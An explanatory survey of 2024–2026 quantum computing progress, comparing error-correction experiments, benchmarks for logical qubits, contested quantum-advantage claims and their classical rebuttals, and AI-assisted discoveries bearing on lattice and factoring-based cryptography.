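In 2025 the Harvard group and its partners presented a machine of up to 448 atoms. *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026), a review of the field, calls it the largest system so far, with up to 96 logical qubits at distance 4. It also reports that moving to a distance-5 surface code reduced the error rate 2.14-fold, using a machine-learning decoder that accounted for lost atoms.

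Google's figure is also 2.14, but the two experiments measured different things. Google's is an average over two steps in distance, and its chip measured the helper qubits in every round. The atom team took one step, from distance 3 to 5, in a circuit of four rounds, and set the helper atoms aside to measure only after the last gate. A distance-5 surface code has 24 checks, so a thousand rounds with fresh helpers each time would take 24,000 helper atoms. A long computation therefore has to measure some atoms and reuse them without disturbing the rest.

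Ion machines had a similar gap. *Quantum error correction with the toric code* (Atom Computing and collaborators, 2026) reports that, as late as June 2026, none had gone beyond eight rounds of error checks. One ion experiment had shown an improvement as code distance increased, but the improvement was in the share of runs that were not discarded.

### Replacing atoms during a computation

Atom Computing's own experiment addressed atom loss, the biggest limitation of neutral atoms. Atoms heat up as they move and interact, and eventually escape. In a ten-round test that kept the data in the same atoms throughout, nearly all of those atoms were gone by the end.

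The team solved this by having data atoms and helper atoms swap roles. A typical atom takes part in two rounds before the machine measures it, cools it and, if it has gone missing, replaces it from a nearby store. The store would run out after about 15 rounds, so every ten rounds the machine refills it from a cloud of cold atoms 30 centimetres below, while the remaining atoms keep their quantum states. With refilling, the rate at which checks signalled errors stayed roughly level for 70 rounds.

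The code was a toric code, a surface code whose opposite edges are joined. The smaller version used 16 data atoms and 16 helper atoms, and the larger used 32 of each. After four rounds, the larger code had a 1.9-fold lower rate of errors in the stored 0-or-1 value, but only a 1.2-fold lower rate of phase errors. Averaged over both kinds, the gain was 1.3-fold.

In the long runs with refilling, the gain from the larger code nearly disappeared. The error rate for the stored value was 0.64% per round in the larger code and 0.63% in the smaller one, and for phase it was 3.0% and 3.4%. The team ran the larger code for 70 rounds and the smaller for 90, with only about 700 runs for each point, so they could have missed a modest difference. Atom Computing and collaborators advise caution in extrapolating from a few rounds and say they cannot rule out error rates that grow with the size of the system.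 They established that an atom machine can keep correcting errors for as long as its operators want, but it is still unclear whether larger codes help it do so.

A distance-7 repetition code held its information for about 225 seconds, much longer than the 10 to 16 seconds that atoms survived in the traps. But a repetition code protects only a classical bit, not a qubit.

### Quantinuum's colour code

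The lowest error rate came from Helios in October 2026. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used color codes, a family whose smallest member is Steane's seven-qubit code. The distance-7 version has 37 data qubits and 36 helper qubits. In each run, the machine prepared a logical state, checked it for errors 20 times and read it out.

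| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failed runs | Errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

A line fitted through the three points shows the error rate falling 12-fold with each step in distance. The individual steps were about 14-fold and 8-fold, but the second figure is based on three failures, too few to tell whether the improvement is slowing. The distance-7 rate could plausibly be from 3 to 9 per million. Even the upper end is about 160 times lower than the rate for Google's distance-7 code.

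Better gates probably explain much of this difference. The Willow chip in Google's 2024 experiment had a two-qubit gate error rate of about 0.33%, roughly four times that of Helios. (The 0.12% listed for Willow earlier is a 2025 figure.) At distance 7, the logical error rate grows roughly as the fourth power of the physical one, so making every operation four times as accurate would lower it about 250-fold. The Helios team also reduced leakage. Each barium ion uses two energy levels to represent 0 and 1, but it can leak into six nearby levels, and a leaked ion spoils every gate it takes part in. The team used laser pulses to return leaked ions to the original two levels. Each cycle of pulses returns almost half of them, and three cycles fit into the time the machine already spends cooling its ions. This lowered the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5. In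 simulations, two-qubit gates accounted for 43% of the remaining error, and storage, mostly while moving ions, for 36%.

The result also bears on Kalai's conjecture about correlated noise. In the illustration given earlier, large groups of qubits fail together about once in 1,200 rounds, but that assumed a gate error rate about six times Helios's. Even at one-sixth of that rate, group failures would have ruined dozens of runs at distance 7. The team saw three failures in 580,000 rounds at that distance.

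If the 12-fold improvement continued, a distance-21 colour code with 661 physical qubits would get below one error in 10¹² rounds, close to the standard at which Gidney would declare victory over the sceptics. At Google's 2024 rate of improvement, a surface code would need almost 8,000. This is a long extrapolation from small codes, and rare faults of the kind that limited Google's repetition codes could stop the improvement before that point.

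Trapped-ion machines are slow, however. The experiment's neural-network decoders took up to half a millisecond per round, about a tenth of the time the machine needed to produce the checks. A round therefore lasts several milliseconds, compared with 1.1 microseconds on Google's chip. At five milliseconds each, the 43 billion rounds in one run of Gidney's RSA-2048 design would take almost seven years. A practical ion machine would need a design with fewer rounds, like IonQ's.

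Those decoders were also less accurate. The 12-fold improvement came from a slower program that processed the data after the experiment, while the neural networks gave a 7-fold or 8-fold improvement. A third program, which the team adapted for live use and tested on recorded data, gave an 11-fold improvement.

Most of these experiments only stored a qubit, but the Helios team also tested gates. It ran random sequences of up to 209 two-qubit Clifford operations, with a round of checks after every seven. The error per operation was 0.095% without encoding, 0.07% at distance 3 and 0.007% at distance 5. At those rates, the longest sequence would fail about 17% of the time without encoding and 1.5% of the time at distance 5. Haroche and Raimond predicted in 1996 that error correction would become "exceedingly difficult" beyond "more than a few gates" (quoted in Preskill 2026, *Quantum error correction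 gets real*), and it took at least 27 years to prove them wrong.

A two-qubit gate at distance 7 would take two blocks of 73 ions, more than Helios holds. The sequences also contained no T gates, so an ordinary computer could simulate them easily.

### Thirty logical qubits in eighty atoms

In September 2026 Infleqtion reported 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, fewer than three atoms per logical qubit. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that the code has a distance of 2, so it cannot correct any errors.

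The simplest code of this kind stores two logical qubits in four physical ones. Its valid states contain only strings with an even number of 1s, such as 0000 and 0011. If one qubit flips, the number of 1s becomes odd and a check detects the error. But a flip of any of the four qubits would give the same check result, so the operator cannot tell which one to flip back. If two qubits flip, the number of 1s is even again and the check detects nothing.

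The operator can therefore only discard the run and start again. If each of the 80 atoms has a 1% chance of a detectable error during a computation, about 45% of runs survive. If the computation is ten times as long, about one run in 3,100 survives.

Correcting errors takes many more atoms than detecting them. With Quantinuum's colour code, 30 logical qubits would need 390 physical qubits at distance 3 and 2,190 at distance 7. Detection can still make a short calculation more accurate, and controlling ten or more code blocks together is useful practice for building a larger machine. But the count of 30 logical qubits doesn't show how long a computation Infleqtion could run, though most readers would assume it does.

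### What discarding costs

Discarding doubtful runs also lowers the reported error rates of codes that can correct errors. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes another code on Helios, which stores two logical qubits in 10 data ions at distance 3 or 20 at distance 6. The larger version cut the error rate 4.5-fold, from about 210 to 46 per million for each logical qubit and round. Discarding the 0.4% of runs in which the decoder least clearly distinguished a logical error from none lowered the rate to about 9 per million, though the uncertainty runs from 2 to 52.

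Losing one run in 250 made the error rate five times lower, but many more runs would be lost in longer computations with more logical qubits. These were short runs with two logical qubits, and the loss works out at one in 10,000 per logical qubit per round. At that rate, with 100 logical qubits, 37% of the runs would survive 100 rounds, and one in 22,000 would survive 1,000 rounds.

Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026) argue in *Scalable logical qubits* that the chance of a run without any detected error falls exponentially with the length of the computation, so discarding every run with a detected error requires exponentially more attempts. They do see a use for discarding within a computation. A machine can throw away a faulty magic state and prepare another before the faulty one touches the data, which wastes one magic state instead of the whole run.

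### A few rounds or many

An experiment can keep every run and still give a flattering error rate if it ends too soon. Some errors need several rounds to build up. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) shows how much difference this can make on an IBM superconducting chip. Between rounds 3 and 13, a distance-6 code had an error rate of 0.33% per round, about 2.4 times lower than at distance 3. Between rounds 61 and 101 its error rate was 0.84%, and the advantage had shrunk to a factor of 1.2. (These figures are for the stored 0-or-1 value. Those for phase are similar.)

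The checks on the IBM chip signalled errors more often as the run went on, and their results became correlated over long stretches of time. Leakage or a slow drift in the surroundings could explain both. On Helios, where lasers clear up leakage during the computation, checks were correlated only with others in the same or adjacent rounds, and the share that signalled errors stayed steady. This is good evidence that Helios avoided the same problem, but only over 20 rounds. Failures were so rare that the team measured the logical error rate only at that length, and did not track how it changed as the run got longer.

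### Who sets the test?

Three recent proposals try to settle what a logical qubit should be able to do. Alice & Bob, the cat-qubit company, published five criteria in June 2026. As The Quantum Insider's *How to Benchmark Logical Qubit Claims* (2026) summarises them, a logical qubit should:

1. outlive the best physical qubit in it;
2. become more reliable as its builders add resources;
3. go through enough rounds for errors to build up;
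4. meet its stated error rate with every run included;
5. keep working for as long as a real computation, from an hour to a week.

The company treats the last one as a bonus. Summaries of the third differ on how many rounds it requires. The Quantum Insider gives the number as several times the code distance, while Quantum Computing Report's *Establishing an analytical framework to benchmark logical qubit performance claims* gives it as equal to the distance. Quantinuum's 20 rounds at distance 7 easily meet the looser version but arguably fall short of the stricter one.

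The second criterion accepts extra photons in a cat qubit as well as a larger code, which suits Alice & Bob's hardware. The third is easiest for superconducting machines, including Alice & Bob's, which can run thousands of rounds in the time an ion trap takes to run one. None of the five requires a gate, so a logical qubit that can only store information could meet them all. By contrast, an undated Microsoft page defines a logical qubit as one that allows some non-trivial computation. That definition would exclude Google's 2024 logical qubit but include the Harvard group's 48.

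In September 2026, Troyer and two colleagues set four conditions for a "scalable" logical qubit. Two of the three work at Microsoft and the third at Qolab, a superconducting-chip company. Under their definition, the machine must correct the qubit repeatedly during the computation. The qubit must support a universal set of fault-tolerant gates, with decoding in real time. Its error rate must fall predictably as the code grows, and there must be a "credible path" to operating hundreds or thousands of such qubits. The researchers expect useful work to require at least about 100 logical qubits with an error rate around 10⁻¹⁰, and codebreaking to require more than 1,000 at 10⁻¹⁵ or better.

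Part of their fourth condition is that the number of physical qubits may grow only in proportion to the number of digits of reliability. Improving the error rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles the digits, so it should take about twice as many qubits. By the earlier estimate for Google's chip, the surface code needs more than five times as many. Taken literally, the limit excludes the plain surface code and the colour code, and favours qLDPC codes and therefore machines that use atoms or ions. That suits Microsoft, which works with companies that build both kinds of machine, but it goes against Qolab's interest.

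In September 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a contest that offers up to $215 million to domestic firms that reach certain milestones (Graham, 2026, *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*). The programme includes a testbed for verifying the results, according to FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race* (2026). The goal is a fault-tolerant machine in 2028, but descriptions of its size vary. Ivezic (2026), in *DOE $215M Q Competition*, gives 100 or more logical qubits, the department has written of the "low hundreds", and Quantum Computing Report gives 150 to 250. A notice from May, before the contest opened, called for 150 to 250 with one error in 100 million operations, as summarised in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing System Architecture Design* (2026).

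The department is the only one of the three without hardware to sell. It has named eight scientific problems on which to judge the machines. These would test useful computation more directly than a qubit count, but Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications*, notes that the department has published no benchmarks for them. The number of physical qubits needed is easier to estimate. If the colour code's error rate kept falling 12-fold with each step up in distance, it would drop below one in 100 million rounds at distance 13, which takes 253 physical qubits per logical qubit. A machine with 150 logical qubits would then need about 38,000 ions, almost 400 times as many as Helios has, though a denser code would need fewer.

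The table compares four of the experiments on the points that an experiment can settle. (A "credible path" to thousands of logical qubits is a forecast, so it has no row.)

| Test | Google, 2024 | Atom Computing, June 2026 | Infleqtion, September 2026 | Quantinuum, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlives its best physical qubit (Alice & Bob) | Yes, 2.4 times | Only with a repetition code | No, unless runs are discarded | Shown for gates, not storage |
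| Improves with code size (Alice & Bob; Microsoft and Qolab) | Yes, 2.14-fold per step | In runs of up to 8 rounds, but not with refilling | No, distance 2 only | Yes, about 12-fold per step |
| Enough rounds of correction (Alice & Bob) | Yes, hundreds | Yes, 70 | No correction | 20, about three times the distance |
| Keeps every run (Alice & Bob) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lasts for hours (Alice & Bob's bonus) | No | No | No | No |
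| Universal gates with real-time correction (Microsoft and Qolab) | No gates | No gates | No correction | Clifford gates, decoded afterwards |
| Logical qubits at once (contest: 100 or more) | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 at distance 7, 6 at distance 3 |
| Error per round (May notice: 10⁻⁸ per operation) | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 6 × 10⁻³ for value, 3 × 10⁻² for phase | Not comparable | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Infleqtion leads only in the number of logical qubits, the figure most likely to make headlines. Quantinuum has by far the lowest error rate, and Google's chip runs error-correction rounds thousands of times faster than Quantinuum's Helios.

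The newest results concern the row on gates. Lavasani and colleagues say the natural next step is a full circuit of Clifford and T gates that becomes more reliable as the code grows, with decoding in real time. In November 2026 JPMorgan and Quantinuum reported algorithms that use only fault-tolerant parts, and Quantinuum's universal computation in December used graphics chips to decode errors while Helios was running. Shor's algorithm needs all of these capabilities for many more operations. Infleqtion ran it earlier on logical qubits, but with a circuit simplified in advance.

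## Has a quantum computer beaten ordinary computers?

Quantum computers have very probably beaten ordinary ones at one artificial task, sampling the output of random circuits. Nobody has shown that they do better at any task of commercial value. Claims that they have beaten ordinary computers at simulating physics are harder to judge, and programmers have already matched several of those results on ordinary computers.

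In 2012, John Preskill described the goal of using controlled quantum systems to perform tasks that ordinary digital computers cannot, and called it "quantum supremacy". Most researchers now say "quantum advantage". Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, sets out the requirements. A programmable quantum machine must carry out a task that is fixed in advance but need not be useful. The task must be too hard for any classical computer of the day, and the classical computing time must grow faster than the quantum time as the task gets larger.

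### Random circuit sampling

A programmer picks gates at random, runs them on qubits that all start at 0, and measures every qubit, which gives a string of 0s and 1s. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with the right frequencies. Random circuits suit early machines because even a short one is hard to simulate, and the known classical methods need exponentially more work as the circuits grow.

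The usual score is the cross-entropy benchmark, or XEB. For n qubits,

XEB = 2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the strings produced) − 1.

Suppose a two-qubit circuit should give 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. A machine that ignores the circuit and tosses coins produces strings whose ideal probabilities average 25%, so it scores 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0. A perfect machine produces the more probable strings more often, which raises the average to 36.5% and the score to 0.46. For large random circuits, a perfect machine scores about 1. A machine that works in one of every 500 runs and otherwise outputs noise scores about 0.002.

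Teams need a circuit's ideal probabilities to compute the score, and no classical computer can work those out for the hardest circuits. Teams therefore test easier circuits and extrapolate. The Chinese group behind the Zuchongzhi 3.0 chip ran circuits on 83 qubits, and also ran versions that divide the chip into four separate patches. Fidelity measures how close the machine's quantum state is to the intended one, from 0 to 100%. *Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage* (2024) reports that the patched circuits had a measured fidelity of 0.030%, against a predicted 0.033%. Quantinuum ran its circuits forwards and then backwards, and counted how often the qubits returned to their starting state.

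### Google's 10,000 years

In October 2019 Google announced that its 53-qubit Sycamore chip had taken 200 seconds to produce samples that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years, which would make the chip about 1.6 billion times faster. IBM replied within days that a supercomputer could do the job in two and a half days, which would cut the factor to about 1,100. Google had assumed that the supercomputer could not hold the whole quantum state, but IBM proposed to store it on the hard disks of Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer.

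IBM's figure was also an estimate, but others later ran the calculation. They used tensor networks, which treat each gate as a small table of numbers and combine the tables one by one. Combining them in a bad order produces intermediate tables too large for any memory. Programmers also took advantage of Sycamore's noise, since a simulation with a target score of 0.002 needs only about one five-hundredth of the work of a perfect one.

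Qiu, Qing and colleagues recount in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) how the time classical computers needed for Sycamore's sampling task fell from days on a small cluster of graphics processors to hours and then minutes. Eventually a classical computer produced better samples than Sycamore in less time.

The 10,000-year estimate applied to one particular algorithm. Nobody had proved that a faster one was impossible, and nobody can prove it for today's experiments either. A claim of quantum advantage compares a machine with the best classical method found so far. Support for the claim grows only slowly, as capable people try and fail to match the machine with classical methods, and one good classical program can refute it.

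### The experiments nobody has simulated

According to Hangleiter, the 2019 random-circuit experiment is the only one that ordinary computers have matched. Simulating a 56-qubit experiment done in China in 2021 is feasible, and would take an estimated few days on thousands of GPUs. Google has since run experiments with 70 qubits, the Chinese group with 83, and Quantinuum with 98. The superconducting chips reach fidelities of around 0.1% and the ion machines around 10%. Ordinary computers have done much better on boson sampling, a related task run on photonic machines, and have simulated all but one of the recent experiments.

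Fewer than half of the colleagues Hangleiter asked agreed with him that quantum advantage had arrived, though he had expected them to. Many remembered the refutation of Google's first claim and had not followed the larger experiments. Aaronson agrees with Hangleiter. In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, he argues that, unless someone finds a breakthrough in classical algorithms, sampling experiments "quite clearly are beating what can easily be simulated".

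The doubters have a point about verification. XEB tracks fidelity only if the noise on each qubit is low enough for the size of the circuit. Above a sharp limit, the score stays high while the fidelity collapses. The 2019 chip was at this limit, and Hangleiter places the later machines safely below it. The extrapolations have also passed one good test, since the true score for 2019 agreed with Google's estimate once classical computers could calculate it.

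Each of these experiments also measured its qubits in only one way, which leaves a less obvious gap in the evidence. An amplitude has both a size and a direction, like the arrows in the Fourier transform, but the results of such a measurement depend only on the size. A state whose amplitudes had the right directions but were all the same size would have a fidelity of about 79%, yet measuring it this way would give uniformly random bits. The fidelity figures are therefore meaningful only if the machine prepared a single state that would have given equally good results under other measurements. Hangleiter thinks physicists can accept this assumption because the gates needed to change the measurement are among the most accurate. A customer who suspects the seller of cheating has less reason to accept it. Hangleiter compares the situation to tests of Bell's theorem in the 1980s, which were convincing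 but still had loopholes.

### IBM's 70 logical qubits

On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced an experiment meant to solve the verification problem. It was one of three experiments on which IBM based its claim of quantum advantage, and IBM challenged others to prove the claim wrong (Greene, 2026, *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*).

The team started with a random circuit made only of the easily simulated Clifford gates, so it could measure directly how well the machine ran it. Extra qubits checked for errors, and the team discarded every run in which they found one. It then added T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, but only where they would not set off the checks. A T gate on IBM's hardware is a software adjustment that adds practically no noise, so the fidelity can fall only if errors that were harmless in the Clifford circuit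 become harmful in the hard one. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) estimate that such errors lower the fidelity by at most about one percentage point. In the revised version of their experiment, they measured a fidelity of 38% for the Clifford circuit and concluded that the hard circuit's fidelity was at least 34.9%.

This argument needs weaker assumptions about noise than XEB does, but it still relies on the machine working as its builders describe, so it would not convince someone who suspected IBM of faking the output.

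The code in the experiment detects errors but does not correct them, although IBM advertised the experiment as "one of the world's largest-known error correction demonstrations". The revised experiment stored 64 logical qubits in 76 physical ones, and the team kept about one run in 2,600. Compared with running the circuit unprotected, this raised the fidelity 131-fold but cut the supply of samples 990-fold. Martiel and colleagues write that error detection cannot scale indefinitely.

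In December, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) described a computation on 70 logical qubits that had taken place "this fall". It was the July experiment, with the same 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. Rojas also wrote that no supercomputer could check the result in a reasonable time, but one had done so in August.

### How the first circuit fell

In *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) calculated the exact probability of each of the 2,051 strings that IBM had published. The calculation took 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs, compared with 16.1 minutes for the quantum run.

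A simulation that follows 70 qubits forward in time may have to store 2⁷⁰ amplitudes. IBM had arranged its qubits in a line, so Manabe and colleagues instead simulated the circuit from one end of the line to the other. Each neighbouring pair of qubits shared a gate in only half of the 70 layers, and each of these gates connects its two qubits through a single two-valued link. The simulation therefore has to track only 35 links at a time, which takes 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) numbers and fits on eight GPUs. The T gates, which were supposed to make the circuit hard to simulate, made no difference to this method.

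Calculating the probabilities of existing strings differs slightly from producing new ones. But a classical computer imitating the quantum machine only has to match its fidelity, which IBM had put at 28.4% or higher. It could generate about 583 good strings and fill in the rest at random. Manabe and colleagues estimated that this would take 10.6 minutes, less time than the quantum run took.

The calculation also showed that the machine had done what IBM said it had, although a classical computer could do it too. The true probabilities implied a fidelity of about 35%, consistent with the team's guarantee.

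IBM's team then joined the ends of the line into a ring, which ruled out the sideways sweep. The revised paper adds Manabe, Gu and Pan as co-authors. It describes the 64-qubit circuit, which has 314 T gates, and reports 1,389 samples collected in 14.5 minutes.

### Why checking made the task easier

The ring experiment's claim to have beaten ordinary computers stood until November, when Qiu and colleagues produced the same number of samples on eight GPUs in 864 seconds. IBM's machine had taken 870 seconds. They guaranteed a fidelity of at least 90.8%, compared with the machine's 34.9%.

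They traced the weakness to the checks. The checks miss a T gate only in places where they would also miss a certain kind of error. Good checks leave few such places, especially early in the circuit, because each check's coverage widens toward the start. IBM's team therefore had to put 278 of the 314 T gates in the last ten of the 73 layers, and only one in the first fifty. Late T gates add little work for a classical computer, because few gates remain to spread their effects.

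Qiu and colleagues also sampled an earlier 70-qubit IBM circuit, which had no T gates but an unusual final measurement. Estimates of the classical time had gone as high as 10²⁵ seconds, or about 300 quadrillion years. Their classical run took 21 minutes. The qubits were so strongly entangled that half of the output bits were fair coin tosses, which left only the other half to calculate. The memory required still grows exponentially, from 256 gigabytes at 70 qubits to about 8,000 at 80 and 260,000 at 90, so the method would become impractical somewhere between 80 and 90 qubits.

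| IBM circuit | Fidelity of the quantum run | Classical result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits in a line, no T gates | About 37% | Exact samples in 21 minutes on 8 GPUs, against 33 minutes for the quantum run |
| 70 qubits in a line, 468 T gates (announced in July) | At least 28.4% | Probabilities of all outputs in 37 minutes on 256 GPUs, against 16 |
| 64 qubits in a ring, 314 T gates | At least 34.9% | Samples of at least 90.8% fidelity in 14 minutes on 8 GPUs, against 14.5 |
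| 64 qubits in a ring, with 35 T gates in the first half | At least 16.2% | Out of reach of the methods used on the others |

IBM posted the last circuit within a week of the classical reply. It has seven checks instead of twelve, to make room for early T gates, and the guaranteed fidelity fell by more than half. This fits the explanation that there is a trade-off between checking a circuit and making it hard to simulate, though Qiu and colleagues warn against drawing a general law from two circuits. They found counterexamples to the simplest versions of such a law, so a circuit that is both hard to simulate and well checked may still be possible.

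The replies came quickly, in part because IBM had posted its circuits and samples on a public site set up for such challenges. As of November, IBM's newest circuit remained unbeaten by ordinary computers, but it had been public for far less time than Google's and Quantinuum's random-circuit experiments.

### Simulating physics

Sampling experiments produce strings that are of no interest in themselves. Other experiments calculate a physical quantity, which another quantum computer can calculate again as a check.

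Google took this approach in October 2025 with an algorithm it called Quantum Echoes. Its Willow chip runs a circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, and runs the circuit backwards. Without the disturbance, the qubits would return to their starting state. The mismatch shows how far the disturbance has spread. Going forwards and back twice makes the answer depend on interference between many possible paths, so it is harder to simulate. The largest calculation used 65 qubits and took 2.1 hours. Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long.

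This is another comparison with known methods, and it leaves less room for classical improvement than the 2019 claim did. In 2019, IBM replied with an estimate more than a million times lower than Google's. A 10,000-fold reduction would nearly erase the lead of Quantum Echoes. Google also worked with chemists to study two molecules, of 15 and 28 atoms, using the method. The results agreed with conventional measurements, but the experiment was small enough for a classical computer to simulate.

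Quantinuum has concentrated on models of materials. In 2025 its researchers used a 56-qubit machine to simulate a simple model of a magnet, using more than 2,000 two-qubit gates. The model settled into a long-lived state, over times that are extremely difficult to simulate accurately on a classical computer. On the newer Helios machine, they simulated electrons hopping between the sites of a lattice and measured the electron pairing that underlies superconductivity. Physicists have studied that model for decades, hoping to explain high-temperature superconductors. The experiment showed that a quantum computer can prepare and measure the relevant states, but it did not explain how those materials work. Vicinanza describes Helios's performance as beyond what can easily be simulated, which leaves open whether a classical computer could simulate it with more effort.

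In 2026, classical methods weakened an earlier claim of this kind. D-Wave had run a magnet simulation on its annealer and described it as beyond classical computers. Joseph Tindall, Miles Stoudenmire and colleagues at the Flatiron Institute in New York tackled the same problem with classical methods. Stoudenmire says in the Simons Foundation's *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of ‘Quantum Supremacy,’ Opens New Research Directions* (2026) that they chose it because it had "a big claim attached to it". Their results, published in *Science* in May, were more accurate than the annealer's for some of the models, according to Hernández's *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* (2026).

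According to Quantum Computing Report, D-Wave objected that the classical team had not reproduced the largest three-dimensional lattices, the most densely connected layouts or all of the quantities measured. If D-Wave is right, the original claim is too broad, but a narrower claim about those cases could still be true. Similarly, classical programs later reproduced the results of IBM's 2023 simulation of magnetism on 127 qubits.

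Physics simulations may be the most useful of these experiments, even when a classical computer does better. Physicists often have several approximate classical methods for a model and no way to tell which to trust. A quantum computer gives them an independent answer, and researchers competing with quantum computers have developed better classical methods.

### What would a working machine be good for?

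Simulating quantum physics and chemistry is the most natural use of a quantum computer, as Feynman suggested, and the one with the most progress. A few machines have produced results about simplified materials that are difficult to check on ordinary computers, but chemistry is further behind. According to Ars Technica's *Sooner than expected?* (2026), roughly 100 logical qubits would be enough to model some simple chemicals completely.

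The molecules that chemists most want to understand would need far larger quantum computers. A standard example is the cluster of iron and molybdenum atoms that lets bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. In 2021 Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated that calculating its energy would take about four million physical qubits and almost four days, assuming gate error rates of 0.1%. That is roughly the size of the codebreaking machines proposed at the time. The quantum computer would also have to be more accurate than the approximate methods chemists already run on ordinary computers, which are good.

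Codebreaking has the strongest theoretical case for a quantum advantage but the weakest practical results, and its factoring record is disputed. Ars Technica's estimate that it requires tens of thousands of logical qubits is out of date, since Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048 needs about 1,400.

For many other problems, including most searches, the known speedup is the square root described earlier, and slow hardware can easily cancel it. Suppose that testing one possible answer takes 1,000 steps on either kind of computer. An ordinary processor might perform a billion steps per second, while Gidney's factoring machine performs one Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds. The quantum computer would match one processor on a search lasting about ten minutes, but would match a million processors working in parallel only on a search lasting about 20 years. Gains in optimisation and finance that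 depend on this speedup are therefore likely to be modest, unless hardware becomes much faster or someone finds better algorithms.

Random circuits might have a small use. A customer could run one on a distant quantum computer to get random numbers, with evidence that nobody had chosen them in advance. Hangleiter suggests this as a possible first application, once customers can check the output with little computation and without trusting the machine.

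Preskill wrote in *Beyond NISQ* (2025) that nobody had demonstrated quantum advantage for a commercially valuable application on a machine without error correction, and that there was no persuasive theoretical reason to expect such an advantage. Hangleiter wrote in a 2026 paper that the task used in the random-circuit experiments was nearly useless except as a demonstration.

### AI finds a quantum attack on lattices

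In late 2026, AI systems began to change the comparison between quantum and classical computers by producing both new quantum algorithms and better classical ones.

The quantum result concerns "post-quantum" encryption, which runs on ordinary computers but is meant to withstand quantum ones. Much of it relies on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors. If someone publishes equations such as 3x + 5y = 9 and 2x + 7y = 4, school algebra quickly gives x and y. If every right-hand side is slightly wrong and there are hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows an efficient method. Designers often arrange the coefficients in a regular pattern so that a computer can store a short key and reconstruct the rest. The main US post-quantum standards are based on lattices with this structure.

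AI at Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern, as Aaronson explained in his blog post *Now It Can Be Told* (30 November 2026). Its running time is "quasi-polynomial", meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, if the size is n = 1,024, a running time of n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, whereas 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

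The algorithm overturns the belief that structured lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, but it does not put anyone's data at risk today. It would be impractical even on a quantum computer that could run Shor's algorithm, because its running time includes enormous constants, though Aaronson cautions that later work often shrinks such constants. He adds that systems based on structured lattices are generally not used alone. He expects designers to fall back on unstructured lattices, which appear to be unaffected but need larger keys. Years earlier, he had asked why designers did not use unstructured lattices from the start, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

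### A faster proof is not a faster attack

*Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾* (Rudich and Rousseau, 29 October 2026) proves that an ordinary computer can find the smallest prime factor of any number N in fewer steps than any fixed positive power of N, once N is large enough. The best previous guarantee for a method without random choices was roughly N^(1/5) steps. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, supplied the ideas and wrote the 35,000-line proof, which the proof-checking program Lean verified. Rudich and Rousseau specified the theorem and checked its statement, but did not read the proof.

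This is a large advance in what mathematicians can guarantee. For RSA-2048, N^(1/5) is about 10¹²³ steps. Codebreakers instead use the number field sieve, which needs about 10³⁵ steps for the same number and whose running time grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. The sieve's speed, however, rests on unproven assumptions.

The theorem does not show how large N has to be before the new method becomes fast. Under the theorem, for every whole number k, the method takes at most C_k × 2^(n/k) steps for a number with n binary digits, where C_k is a constant that depends on k. Matching the sieve on RSA-2048 would require a k of about 18 and a small C₁₈. The theorem gives no value for C₁₈, which could be so large that the method is useless for numbers of any size used in encryption. The proof therefore does not by itself threaten RSA keys.

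### The weaknesses announced in December

A third discovery concerns encryption already in use, and the public knows much less about it. At the start of December, US and British security agencies and several technology companies urged organisations to move to post-quantum encryption sooner, without giving a reason. The cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite gave three possible explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* (3 December): a new attack for ordinary computers, a quantum attack that needs a smaller machine, or better quantum error correction. He said that no public information favoured one explanation over another.

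Two days later, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) gave part of the answer. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding the methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the research does not break RSA-2048. That also counts against the November rumours of a fast classical factoring method.

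The companies recommend standards built on the same kind of lattices that Anthropic's algorithm attacks. However, the two findings affect different encryption, and the lattice attack would be impractical even on a machine large enough to break RSA. Moving to the new standards replaces encryption that Shor's algorithm could break with encryption that no known practical attack can break.

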